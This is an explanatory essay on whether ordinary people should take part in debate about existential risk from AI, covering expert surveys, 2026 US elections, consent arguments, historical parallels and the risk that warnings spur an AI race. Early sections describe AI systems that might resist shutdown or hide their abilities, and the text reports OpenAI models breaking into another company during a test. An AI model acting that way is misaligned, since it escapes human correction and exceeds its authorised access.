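# Public conversation about AI risk: whether ordinary people should take part, and how they have been reached

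## How AI risk became a public subject

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. For decades, the people who discussed it were mostly researchers, philosophers and readers of a few internet forums. That began to change at the end of 2022. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, describes the question as now part of mainstream scientific and policy debate. As the subject has become more public, disputes have arisen over whether ordinary people should take part in the discussion and how hearing the argument affects their opinions.

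### What the danger is supposed to be

Superintelligence means an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. Few researchers think one exists yet. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, which used a similar definition, 5.9% thought superintelligence already existed, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. This might leave them alive but powerless, so survey questions usually cover extinction and "disempowerment" together.

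In its guide *How to discuss AI Risks*, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, reduces the worry to two claims: many experts expect AI far smarter than humans soon, and there is a good chance that people will be unable to control what it does. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so they cannot be sure that it ends up pursuing what they meant. Researchers call the work of making a system pursue what its developers intend "alignment". Whatever it pursues, a system will probably get further if it keeps running, gathers resources and avoids interference (a pattern known as instrumental convergence), so a capable one might resist being switched off although nobody wanted it to. People can correct a weak system that behaves this way, but they may not be able to correct one that plans, persuades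 and hacks better than they do. If AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, a loop known as recursive self-improvement, there may be little time to find out whether they can.

The argument is about AI systems that nobody has built. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and that researchers had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He also said that the risk from current models was low. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* includes this distinction, which headlines can easily omit.

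Sceptics dispute different parts of the argument. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, doubts the physical part. He told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making a lethal virus depends on getting sequence, temperature and order right, and that most attempts would fail. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in effect that a clever enough system could trick a human into doing the lab work. Xing's point is strong against any system resembling today's, but weaker against one assumed to surpass every living biologist. The argument then rests mostly on that assumption, which is roughly the concern of Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objects that nobody can prove or disprove such claims. According to CityNews'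 *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), many AI researchers worry less about an AI that turns on humanity than about people who use AI to wipe out their enemies.

### Awareness, concern and salience

A voter in the American midterm elections of November 2026 might have heard that AI could one day escape human control. This is awareness, and she can have it without believing the claim. If she tells a pollster that the possibility worries her, she is expressing concern. She may still vote on the cost of living if AI has low salience for her, meaning that it ranks far down among the problems she considers important.

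Real voters behaved much like this. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI ranked last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1%. Yet when respondents chose industries for Democrats to crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, alongside health insurers and drug makers. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, compares those answers with the local ballot measures on data centres, where the side opposing development won 40 of 41 contests.

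In the exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of voters called data centres a major factor, which seems to contradict Buchanan. The most likely explanation is the form of the question. People asked to name the one issue that most influenced their vote will rarely name AI, but the same people may call it "major" when they can rate several issues. Their concerns were mostly about electricity, water, jobs and the AI industry at large, and opposition to a local data centre doesn't show what a voter thinks about extinction.

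### From forums to the ballot

The idea that AI could be dangerous is much older than the technology that made it famous. In March 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge gave a talk called "The Coming Technological Singularity: How to Survive in the Post-Human Era". *Will AI kill us all* (2026) attributes a more qualified form of Vinge's expectation to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which AI speeds up research, which yields better AI, which speeds up research further. In the 2000s the discussion moved to small institutes and online, especially to LessWrong, a forum that the self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to general bookshops in 2014.

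University AI researchers mostly stayed out of the public discussion. The field had been through "AI winters", periods in which its reputation suffered because researchers had promised too much. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic in the field, describes how researchers came to value rigorous results over predictions as a result. So the people with the most technical standing had a professional reason to keep quiet, and those willing to speculate were easy to dismiss as amateurs.

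OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, letting anyone with a browser try the technology. Expert forecasts also changed. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 they gave even odds of this happening by 2061, and in 2022 the date was still 2059. In 2023 it was 2047, and by the end of 2024 it was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The largest change came between the last survey before ChatGPT's release and the first one after it.

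Two public appeals followed within months. The first was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. It called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause. The letter covered both existential risk, including the loss of control over civilisation, and present harms, meaning damage from AI already in use, such as propaganda and lost jobs. Elon Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists in the field, but no leading laboratory paused.

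The second appeal, in May 2023, was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety that addressed only extinction: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It asked for no particular policy, which must have made it easier to sign. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) recounts that hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. That July, 70% of 1,001 American voters in a YouGov poll agreed with the sentence, and it was now hard to describe the worry as a fringe concern.

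According to a Bloomberg analysis that Insider.gr carried in Greek, the "doomers", who expect a catastrophe, seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before autumn 2026, as public discussion turned to AI's economic promise and dangers. The analysis dates the return of their fears to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company during a test. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) noted that a resignation at Anthropic in September brought the debate to a large audience of non-experts.

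By then AI was a partisan issue in the United States. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) describes the two sides. The Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill in June to halt the building of new data centres until legislation protected the public from AI's dangers; it has not become law. The Trump administration wanted companies to regulate themselves and to outrun China. The unease that reached the campaigns was vaguer than anything in the 2023 statement. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic candidates, told the webinar that Mills reports on that voters were not angry about one specific thing AI had done, but felt that the world was spinning faster and slipping out of their control.

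### Who the experts are, and how far apart

This field has no professional licence, so surveys have to choose whom to count as an expert. Most define an expert as anyone who has published at a leading AI conference, which includes thousands of people who have never worked on existential risk. Others count safety researchers, company staff or professional forecasters. These groups answer differently, so the definition affects the results.

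The most quoted figures come from the AI Impacts surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 published researchers. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among the 1,321 people who responded to it was 5%. Kestin and Soares report a mean of 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Responses also varied with the wording of the question. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

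AI Impacts gathered a fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only slightly, to 18.3%. This suggests that the doubling overstates the change, because people answer such questions in round numbers and a modest shift of respondents from "5" to "10" is enough to move the median. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy.

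These surveys have weaknesses. In the latest round, only 10% of the 19,874 invitations got a reply, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the 2023 question was framed and relayed the complaint that speculation about extinction draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader says that misunderstandings have made the method look weaker than it is.

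Extinction was not the respondents' top concern. In the 2024 round, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI that makes false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk, unprompted, as their main worry. Respondents also disagreed on a remedy, despite their high estimates of the danger: 34% wanted faster progress over the next five years, 34% wanted slower progress, and 29% preferred the current pace.

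Individual estimates vary widely. Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, puts the risk at effectively zero, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. Field (2025) investigated why estimates differ so much in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("p(doom)" is slang for one's estimate of the risk). He surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning and found that their beliefs fell into two groups. Some see AI as a controllable tool, without goals of its own, that people can always turn off, while others expect an uncontrollable agent that develops drives towards self-preservation. On a five-point scale of agreement with the claim that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI, academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29.

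Field also found that 63% of his respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and that the least worried knew the least about such ideas. Lack of knowledge may not explain their scepticism, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers knew less than other respondents about some standard concepts in AI, but there were only about ten of them, most from the fellowship programme Field belonged to. Field's firmer result is that 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

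AI researchers in universities and companies also disagree. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters differed on the chance that, in the next few years, six years' worth of AI progress will happen in two. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among generalists with strong records.

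Some alarming expert figures concern catastrophes far short of human extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds, with 272 participants from many countries. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business went on as usual. "Catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. The experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most exposed to these risks, and AI developers and governments to be the most responsible for dealing with them.

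## The argument that AI risk is too important to leave to experts

People who want a wider discussion of AI risk usually start from the mismatch between who is exposed to it and who is responsible for dealing with it, but they draw different arguments from this. Some appeal to the public's right to be asked, some to the limits of technical knowledge, and some to the motives of experts. Campaigners often make the practical point that politicians neglect issues voters pay no attention to. These arguments have to be tested separately, because giving the public a veto needs more support than keeping it informed.

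### Consent

Senator Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent, complained on 15 September 2026 that "the public has had virtually no input into the AI revolution". He was speaking to nearly 300 people in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute organised. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, spoke straight after him and shared the complaint, but WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that they agreed on little else. Sanders hoped for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted Chinese nationals out of American laboratories. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026).

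The moral argument behind the complaint is that nobody should expose other people to a grave danger without giving them a say in it. The companies building advanced AI may be exposing everyone to such a danger, so everyone should have a say in whether and how they continue. Sanders had already told Vermonters that AI and robotics would affect "every man, woman, and child" in the country (*Sen. Sanders seeks Vermonters' views on AI, robotics technology*, 2026). A forum post, *The perpetual technological cage*, adds that unless superintelligence comes about under a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the gains.

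As it stands, the first premise would forbid too much. Cars were put on the road without every pedestrian's consent. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable version, in which everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that right gives way when the risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the person's own advantage. A pedestrian accepts the risk from drivers partly because she also depends on ambulances and deliveries. If Hansson is right, the consent argument depends on whether the people at risk from AI stand to gain enough from it, which the two sides dispute. A patient whose disease advanced AI might cure also stands to lose if development stops, and nobody has asked for his consent either. One can reply that humanity can recover from a delay but not from extinction, though the patient may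 die before development resumes.

It is also unclear what having a say means. If each person had a veto, nothing would go ahead, so the argument must be about collective decisions. The best-known attempt to put such a decision in writing is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute launched it on 22 October 2025, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy ...". They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, five Nobel laureates and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. One of the institute's pages gives 71,390 signatures, and another gives 134,015.

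Both conditions must be met before the prohibition is lifted, so either scientists or the public could keep it in place. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which announced the statement, quotes Stuart Russell defending the text as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the scientific condition but not the public one, because the prohibition would remain if most people didn't want a superintelligence, even if every scientist thought it safe. Giving the public this veto goes well beyond safety engineering, and only something like the consent argument can justify it.

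The statement does not specify whose buy-in counts or how to measure it. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and that the institute had. The institute had polled Americans, who are about 4% of humanity. In that poll, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present, largely unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". If he counted everyone outside the 5%, his figure includes people who had no opinion or wanted only modest rules.

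House Speaker Mike Johnson raised a harder problem the same weekend that AI executives were calling for a slowdown, telling CNN that America could not impose a moratorium because China would overtake it. Voters can refuse a danger only if their government controls the people who create it, and the US government doesn't control laboratories in China. Sanders and the Texas congressman Greg Casar have tried to address this in their bill to ban superintelligence, which would commit the United States to seeking international agreements. But neither the American nor the Chinese public would have a say if the other country decided to go ahead. The need for public consent is a good reason for governments to take these decisions away from companies and negotiate with each other, but it doesn't give a majority in one country the right to accept the risk for everyone else.

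### How much risk is worth what benefit

Experts can estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is, but whether to accept that risk depends on how much people value what they might gain and lose. Even perfect technical knowledge would give experts no special authority on that question, so the decision should not be theirs alone.

A simple model shows the division of labour. Let *p* be the probability that building a superintelligence ends in catastrophe, *B* the value of the benefits if it goes well, and *L* the size of the loss if it doesn't, with never building it counted as zero. Building is then worthwhile on average if

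(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

Someone who thinks the loss would be nine times as large as the benefit should accept any risk below 10%, while someone who thinks it would be 99 times as large should refuse any risk above 1%. If both put the risk at 5%, the median answer in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the first will build and the second will refuse, although they agree on every fact. The size of the loss depends heavily on whether one counts only people now alive or also the generations who would never be born, and we can't determine by experiment which is right. Weighting gains and losses by their probability is itself a moral choice, since some people think that no benefit justifies gambling with everybody's life.

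Differences in values hardly matter, though, when *p* is close to zero or one. Almost nobody would build a machine that was certain to kill everyone, and few would object to one that was certain to be safe and useful. Values decide the question only when *p* is somewhere in between, as many expert estimates are. If new evidence moves those estimates to either end, the argument from values will lose most of its force.

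Dietram Scheufele, Dominique Brossard and Todd Newman, social scientists who study science communication, make a broader version of this argument in *Experts Alone Can't Handle AI*, which Civil Beat republished from The Conversation in 2023. They argue that experts working alone will miss questions that matter to everyone else. They cite Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and society, who said that if a society fails to ask "the right questions, the ones people care about", the science will not produce the right answers for it. They write that what people should use AI for is a more urgent question than the technical one of what it can do.

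Their main example is the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where scientists drew up safety rules for recombinant DNA research, which moves genes from one organism to another, with minimal public input. The authors suggest that wider participation would have put cost and access on the agenda, which might have avoided the high price of recent gene therapies for sickle cell disease. That attributes a lot to one meeting. Those prices also depend on patents, insurance and half a century of American health policy, which a conference on laboratory safety had no power over. The example does show that a group of biologists will probably define a biological risk in terms of biology.

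Self-driving cars are an example of how experts can overlook an important question without being wrong about anything. Engineers liked to debate how a car should choose between victims in an unavoidable crash, which they could treat as a programming problem. In the Future of Life Institute's *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, said it was far more important to ask what kind of cities and transport systems the cars would bring about.

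The three social scientists discuss cases such as who gets a hospital bed in a pandemic, which depend mostly on values. They were not writing about extinction, and they say that AI "might not wipe out humanity anytime soon". Decisions about existential risk depend much more on whether anyone can control the system at all, a technical question that lay people cannot answer.

### Interested experts

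People tend to judge badly when their income depends on the answer. Many of those who know most about the newest AI systems work for the companies that sell them, and experts outside the companies disagree with each other. People who make this argument conclude that the public cannot safely hand the decision to any group. In the discussion with Stilgoe, Andrew Maynard, a physicist who runs a risk laboratory at Arizona State University, gave an example of how financial interest biases judgments of risk. The maker of a very expensive drug will point to its mild side effects and call it low-risk, but the company's list of risks will not mention that only a few rich patients can afford it.

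Applied to AI, this predicts that company experts will play down the danger, but many have done the opposite. The heads of the leading laboratories signed the extinction statement of 2023, and leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in September 2026. Cynics will answer that talk of enormous danger advertises a very powerful product, and that regulation burdens small rivals more than large ones. They may sometimes be right. But if self-interest can explain both warnings and reassurances, we can't learn much about whether speakers are correct from knowing that they have an interest. Their interest is still a reason to check what they say, especially when a company vouches for its own safeguards.

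The interest argument is therefore strongest against self-regulation. Johnson said that companies, not Congress, must be responsible for policing safety, which would let the people with the largest financial stake decide when the danger is too great. Leaving that decision to elected politicians is also a problem. In a 2020 survey by the social scientists' team, only 8.5% of Americans mostly or very much trusted Congress to keep society's interest in mind in the development of AI, about the same as the 9.5% who trusted Facebook. Campaigners for regulation have interests too. Anthropic, for example, is a major backer of Public First, a political network that supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

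Disagreement among experts doesn't make anyone else competent. A patient whose two surgeons disagree would do better to get a third opinion from someone with no stake in the operation than to diagnose herself. She would then decide whether the risk was worth it. The Sanders and Casar bill follows roughly this pattern. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders said that the future must not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", but the new federal agency he wants would take its scientific advice from a board of AI experts. He still needs experts but objects to who employs them. A regulator would have to recruit many of them from the companies it is supposed to watch, so part of that problem would remain.

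### Political demand

Trippenbach, Scala and their co-authors, who study how to mobilise the public on AI, give the most practical argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They say that governments act on the issues voters rank high, while elites and organised interests mostly determine what happens on the rest. Voters rank AI low and the AI industry is well organised, so policy will favour the industry unless the public starts to care more. Unlike the moral arguments, this one would hold even if experts were wise and disinterested, because their advice would still need voters' support.

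The premises draw on research, including a count of nearly 300 American interest groups credited with some policy change since 1945. But a count of successes can't show how often such campaigns fail. The authors expected the AI industry to copy the cryptocurrency lobby, which had spent heavily on elections through "super PACs", committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns. The industry did, so the midterms of November 2026 were a partial test of the argument.

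*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The most it spent on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The two biggest networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that attributes the cutback to public distrust of AI and data centres. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

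This seems to count against the argument, because AI came last among voters' stated reasons and the organised money still failed to dominate. But Republicans in general had a bad night, and most of the Republicans supported by AI money from either side lost, so the South Carolina result may have had more to do with the party than with AI. The contest most clearly about AI was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not defeat Bores's position. Election results also don't show which candidates kept quiet about AI for fear of becoming the next target.

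Congress gave some support to the premise that politicians follow demand. After voters complained about their electricity bills, the House was preparing in September to vote on a bill to protect households from price rises caused by data centres. NPR's report called this a nod to voters' anxiety over AI. The House had no comparable vote scheduled on loss of control. Local voters also passed ballot measures on data centres, although the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to ordinary zoning rules. Campaigners who want action on existential risk cannot assume that a general dislike of AI will produce it. A government under pressure may choose whichever popular measure is easiest, and that could have no effect on existential risk.

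### Lippmann, Dewey and the competence objection

The usual reply to these arguments is that most people do not understand AI and never will. They cannot assess whether a system is hiding its abilities or whether an alignment method would work on a more capable model. On this view, giving them a say will lead to bad decisions, perhaps fatal ones, and harm the same public that the arguments are meant to protect.

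The American journalist Walter Lippmann developed this objection a century ago. In *Public Opinion* (1922) he argued that the world had become too large and complicated for citizens to know directly, so they act on the pictures in their heads, which they get from newspapers, stereotypes and rumour. He didn't think better schooling would cure this, because nobody has time to master every public question. He wanted bureaus of specialists to supply officials with reliable information. In the gloomier *The Phantom Public* (1925), he compared the public to a theatre-goer who arrives in the middle of the third act and leaves before the end, staying just long enough to decide who is the hero and who is the villain.

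The philosopher John Dewey reviewed both books with admiration and replied at length in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He accepted much of Lippmann's description of the citizen but denied that it justified rule by experts, because experts who lose touch with other people's needs become a class with interests of their own. "The man who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches", he wrote, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Dewey thought citizens had to be able to judge what other people's findings meant for their common concerns, without having to investigate for themselves, and that open publication and better discussion could improve that ability. The historian Michael Schudson argued in 2008 that the common view of the exchange as a contest between technocracy and democracy is largely a later invention, and that Lippmann wanted experts to inform elected government,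 never to replace it.

Dewey's shoe analogy doesn't apply well to extinction. People know that a shoe pinches because they are wearing it, and they can complain and get another. No one has experienced losing control to a superintelligence, and no one would be left to complain if it caused extinction. The public knows from experience about the harms of data centres, lost jobs and chatbots that harm teenagers. It has only lesser incidents to go by when judging existential risk, such as the break-in by OpenAI's models, and it needs experts to explain how closely such an incident resembles the larger danger.

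Lippmann's later book is, surprisingly, more helpful to the democratic side. He thought that outsiders who could not judge the substance of a dispute could still judge how the parties behaved. They could ask which side was least willing to submit its whole claim to an inquiry and abide by the result. Without knowing any machine learning, a voter can find out whether a company lets independent testers in, reports its accidents promptly, and does what it promised to do if its systems became dangerous. A company might pass this test and still be wrong, since outsiders cannot tell a sincere belief in a faulty safety method from a sincere belief in a sound one. But voters can learn something from a company's refusal to face an inquiry, even if they could not have followed the inquiry itself.

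Lay people can also judge how much risk they would accept for which benefits, and whether a policy is fair to the people it burdens. They have to trust experts on how reliable technical tests are and, to a large extent, on how likely disaster is. The speed of AI progress is particularly hard to judge. Trippenbach and colleagues point to experiments in which people underestimate exponential growth, meaning growth that compounds like interest on a debt. Highly educated people and people who know about this mistake still make it. This weakens the public's judgment of urgency, but it also suggests that intelligence and training in another field aren't enough to judge urgency well. AI researchers' own forecasts have jumped from one survey to the next, so knowing how to build AI systems may not make someone good at predicting how they will develop.

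### The atomic scientists' campaign

Scientists have warned about the danger of their own work before. In June 1945, before the first atomic bomb test, a committee at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, warned the American government that using the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. Its members claimed no authority over policy, but wrote that they had found themselves "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware. The report was secret, and it did not prevent the bombing.

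After Hiroshima they could speak openly. Scientists from the project's sites formed what became the Federation of American Scientists, and the Chicago group founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945. They lectured, briefed reporters and published *One World or None* (1946), a collection of essays that sold about 100,000 copies. They first campaigned against the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department supported and which would have allowed serving officers to run atomic energy under severe secrecy rules. The House committee at first held a single day of hearings on it. The scientists travelled to Washington to lobby against the bill, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival one, and in August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put the field under a civilian commission but still imposed strict secrecy rules.

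The scientists failed in their larger aim, international control of atomic energy. The United States presented a plan to the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union would not accept it and tested its own bomb in 1949. Little had changed by January 1950, when Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb after a debate held almost entirely in secret, and against the recommendation his scientific advisers had made a few months earlier. Historians disagree about whether the fear the scientists had spread helped their cause.

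The atomic scientists' campaign most resembles the AI case in its politics. In both, insiders warned about something they had helped to make, while great-power rivalry gave each government a reason to press on. The scientists won when Congress was considering a bill and they could propose a better one, but lost when success depended on the Soviet Union. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence now have a bill, but Johnson's objection about China is the one that defeated the scientists' larger plan.

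The public had very different evidence about the atomic bomb than it has about AI. By the time the atomic scientists began to campaign, the bomb had destroyed two cities and no physicist doubted that it worked. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar point about later protests, which drew on images of Hiroshima and many people's own memories of wartime bombing. AI researchers are asking people to believe in a danger that has caused no comparable disaster, and they disagree among themselves about whether it is real. The atomic scientists could leave the physics aside and argue about who should control the bomb, but in the AI debate people are arguing about the technical and political questions at the same time. The bomb was also a government project, so Congress could decide who would run it, whereas private companies own the leading AI systems and are still selling them.

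### The residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Cambridge is a closer test of whether ordinary people can handle a technical risk. In 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments at the second-highest of four containment levels. Some scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease, while others thought this was nearly impossible, and Harvard's own faculty was divided. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings and asked the scientists to leave out the jargon because most of the people in the room, including him, were laymen. In July the city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier work, and it later extended the halt.

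The city manager then appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, made up of residents with no part in the research. Its chair was a former mayor who sold heating oil. The other members included a nurse, a nun, a doctor, a structural engineer and Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher of science who later wrote a history of the controversy. They spent more than 100 hours on the question over about four months, visited laboratories, and held a mock trial in which scientists from the two sides questioned each other in front of the board.

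In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under stricter conditions than the national guidelines required, including checks on whether the laboratory organisms were surviving in the bodies of the people who worked with them. The board also argued that the research needed public consent, writing that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify introducing risks to the public "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". The council turned the recommendations into law that February, banned experiments at the highest containment level, and set up a permanent committee to oversee the work.

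The lay board neither panicked nor simply approved what Harvard wanted. Its members faced disagreeing experts and an institution with a stake in the outcome, much as the public does with AI, and they dealt with both by having the experts cross-examine each other. It is harder to say whether they got the biology right. The feared epidemics never came and the national authorities soon relaxed their rules, which suggests that the extra precautions were unnecessary, but nobody could have known that in 1976. The board did produce a decision that the scientists could work under and the city would accept. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

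Much of this depended on the problem being small. The board had to consider one city, a few laboratories and a narrow question about public health. Its members could walk through the rooms where the work would take place, and the city could enforce the answer. If they had been too lenient, monitoring might have revealed the mistake in time to stop the work. Developers can train an advanced AI system in one country and release it in every other, and a board that visited a data centre would see only racks of computers. The biologists also had containment methods that outsiders could inspect, while researchers have yet to agree on what would contain a superintelligence.

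The Cambridge board's procedure is easier to copy than its authority. Several governments and research groups have since asked randomly chosen citizens to deliberate about AI, with the same mix of time, evidence and opposing experts. Most of these panels can only advise, whereas the Cambridge board reported to a council that had already stopped the experiments and was waiting for its answer.

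## Whether spreading the warning could do harm

Unlike the Cambridge board, the public has to discuss a technology while companies are still building it, and the discussion may affect what people fund, build, vote for or attack. Someone can agree that everyone deserves a say and still think that campaigns to spread the alarm will make a catastrophe more likely. This worry can be checked against evidence, although much of that evidence comes from single cases.

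### Warnings and the race to build AI

An AI system able to end humanity could probably also make its owner very rich or win a war, so an investor or general who hears the warning may pay more attention to the power than to the danger. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, discussed this problem in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023). He feared that people who learned how powerful AI might become, without understanding why it would be hard to control, would decide to build it before somebody worse did.

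Something like this happened when the leading laboratories began. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, describes how Yudkowsky, who at first wanted to speed up superintelligence, influenced the billionaire Peter Thiel's early AI investments and helped connect him with DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, adds that Altman called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman's 2023 post also suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve a Nobel peace prize for it, so Altman may have been partly teasing a critic.

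The OpenAI founders' writings are better evidence. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Elon Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI in December. In Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a countervailing force to Google*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says the founders did not trust Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, with so much power. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI years later, but a 2017 email to Musk from two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, confirms that they shared this fear.

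People worried about AI also helped fund the laboratories. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, hoping to influence its approach to safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

It is much harder to say how much all this sped up AI. DeepMind's founders already wanted to build general AI and might have found another investor. The commercial race also had other causes. In 2012 a neural network from Hinton's group won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google bought his company a few months later. Some defenders of the early warnings add that laboratories founded by worried people are better than the alternatives. This is true only if worry has made the founders more cautious than others would have been under the same competition, and nobody can observe the laboratories that would otherwise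 have existed.

These early warnings reached a few rich technologists who could start a laboratory, unlike a nurse or a bus driver. Investors also don't need a public campaign to learn that AI is powerful now. Anthropic made a record stock-market debut in November 2026, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Police raid South Korean man’s home over threat to Claude AI chatbot*. The race objection is therefore weaker against public campaigns today than it was against private conversations in 2010.

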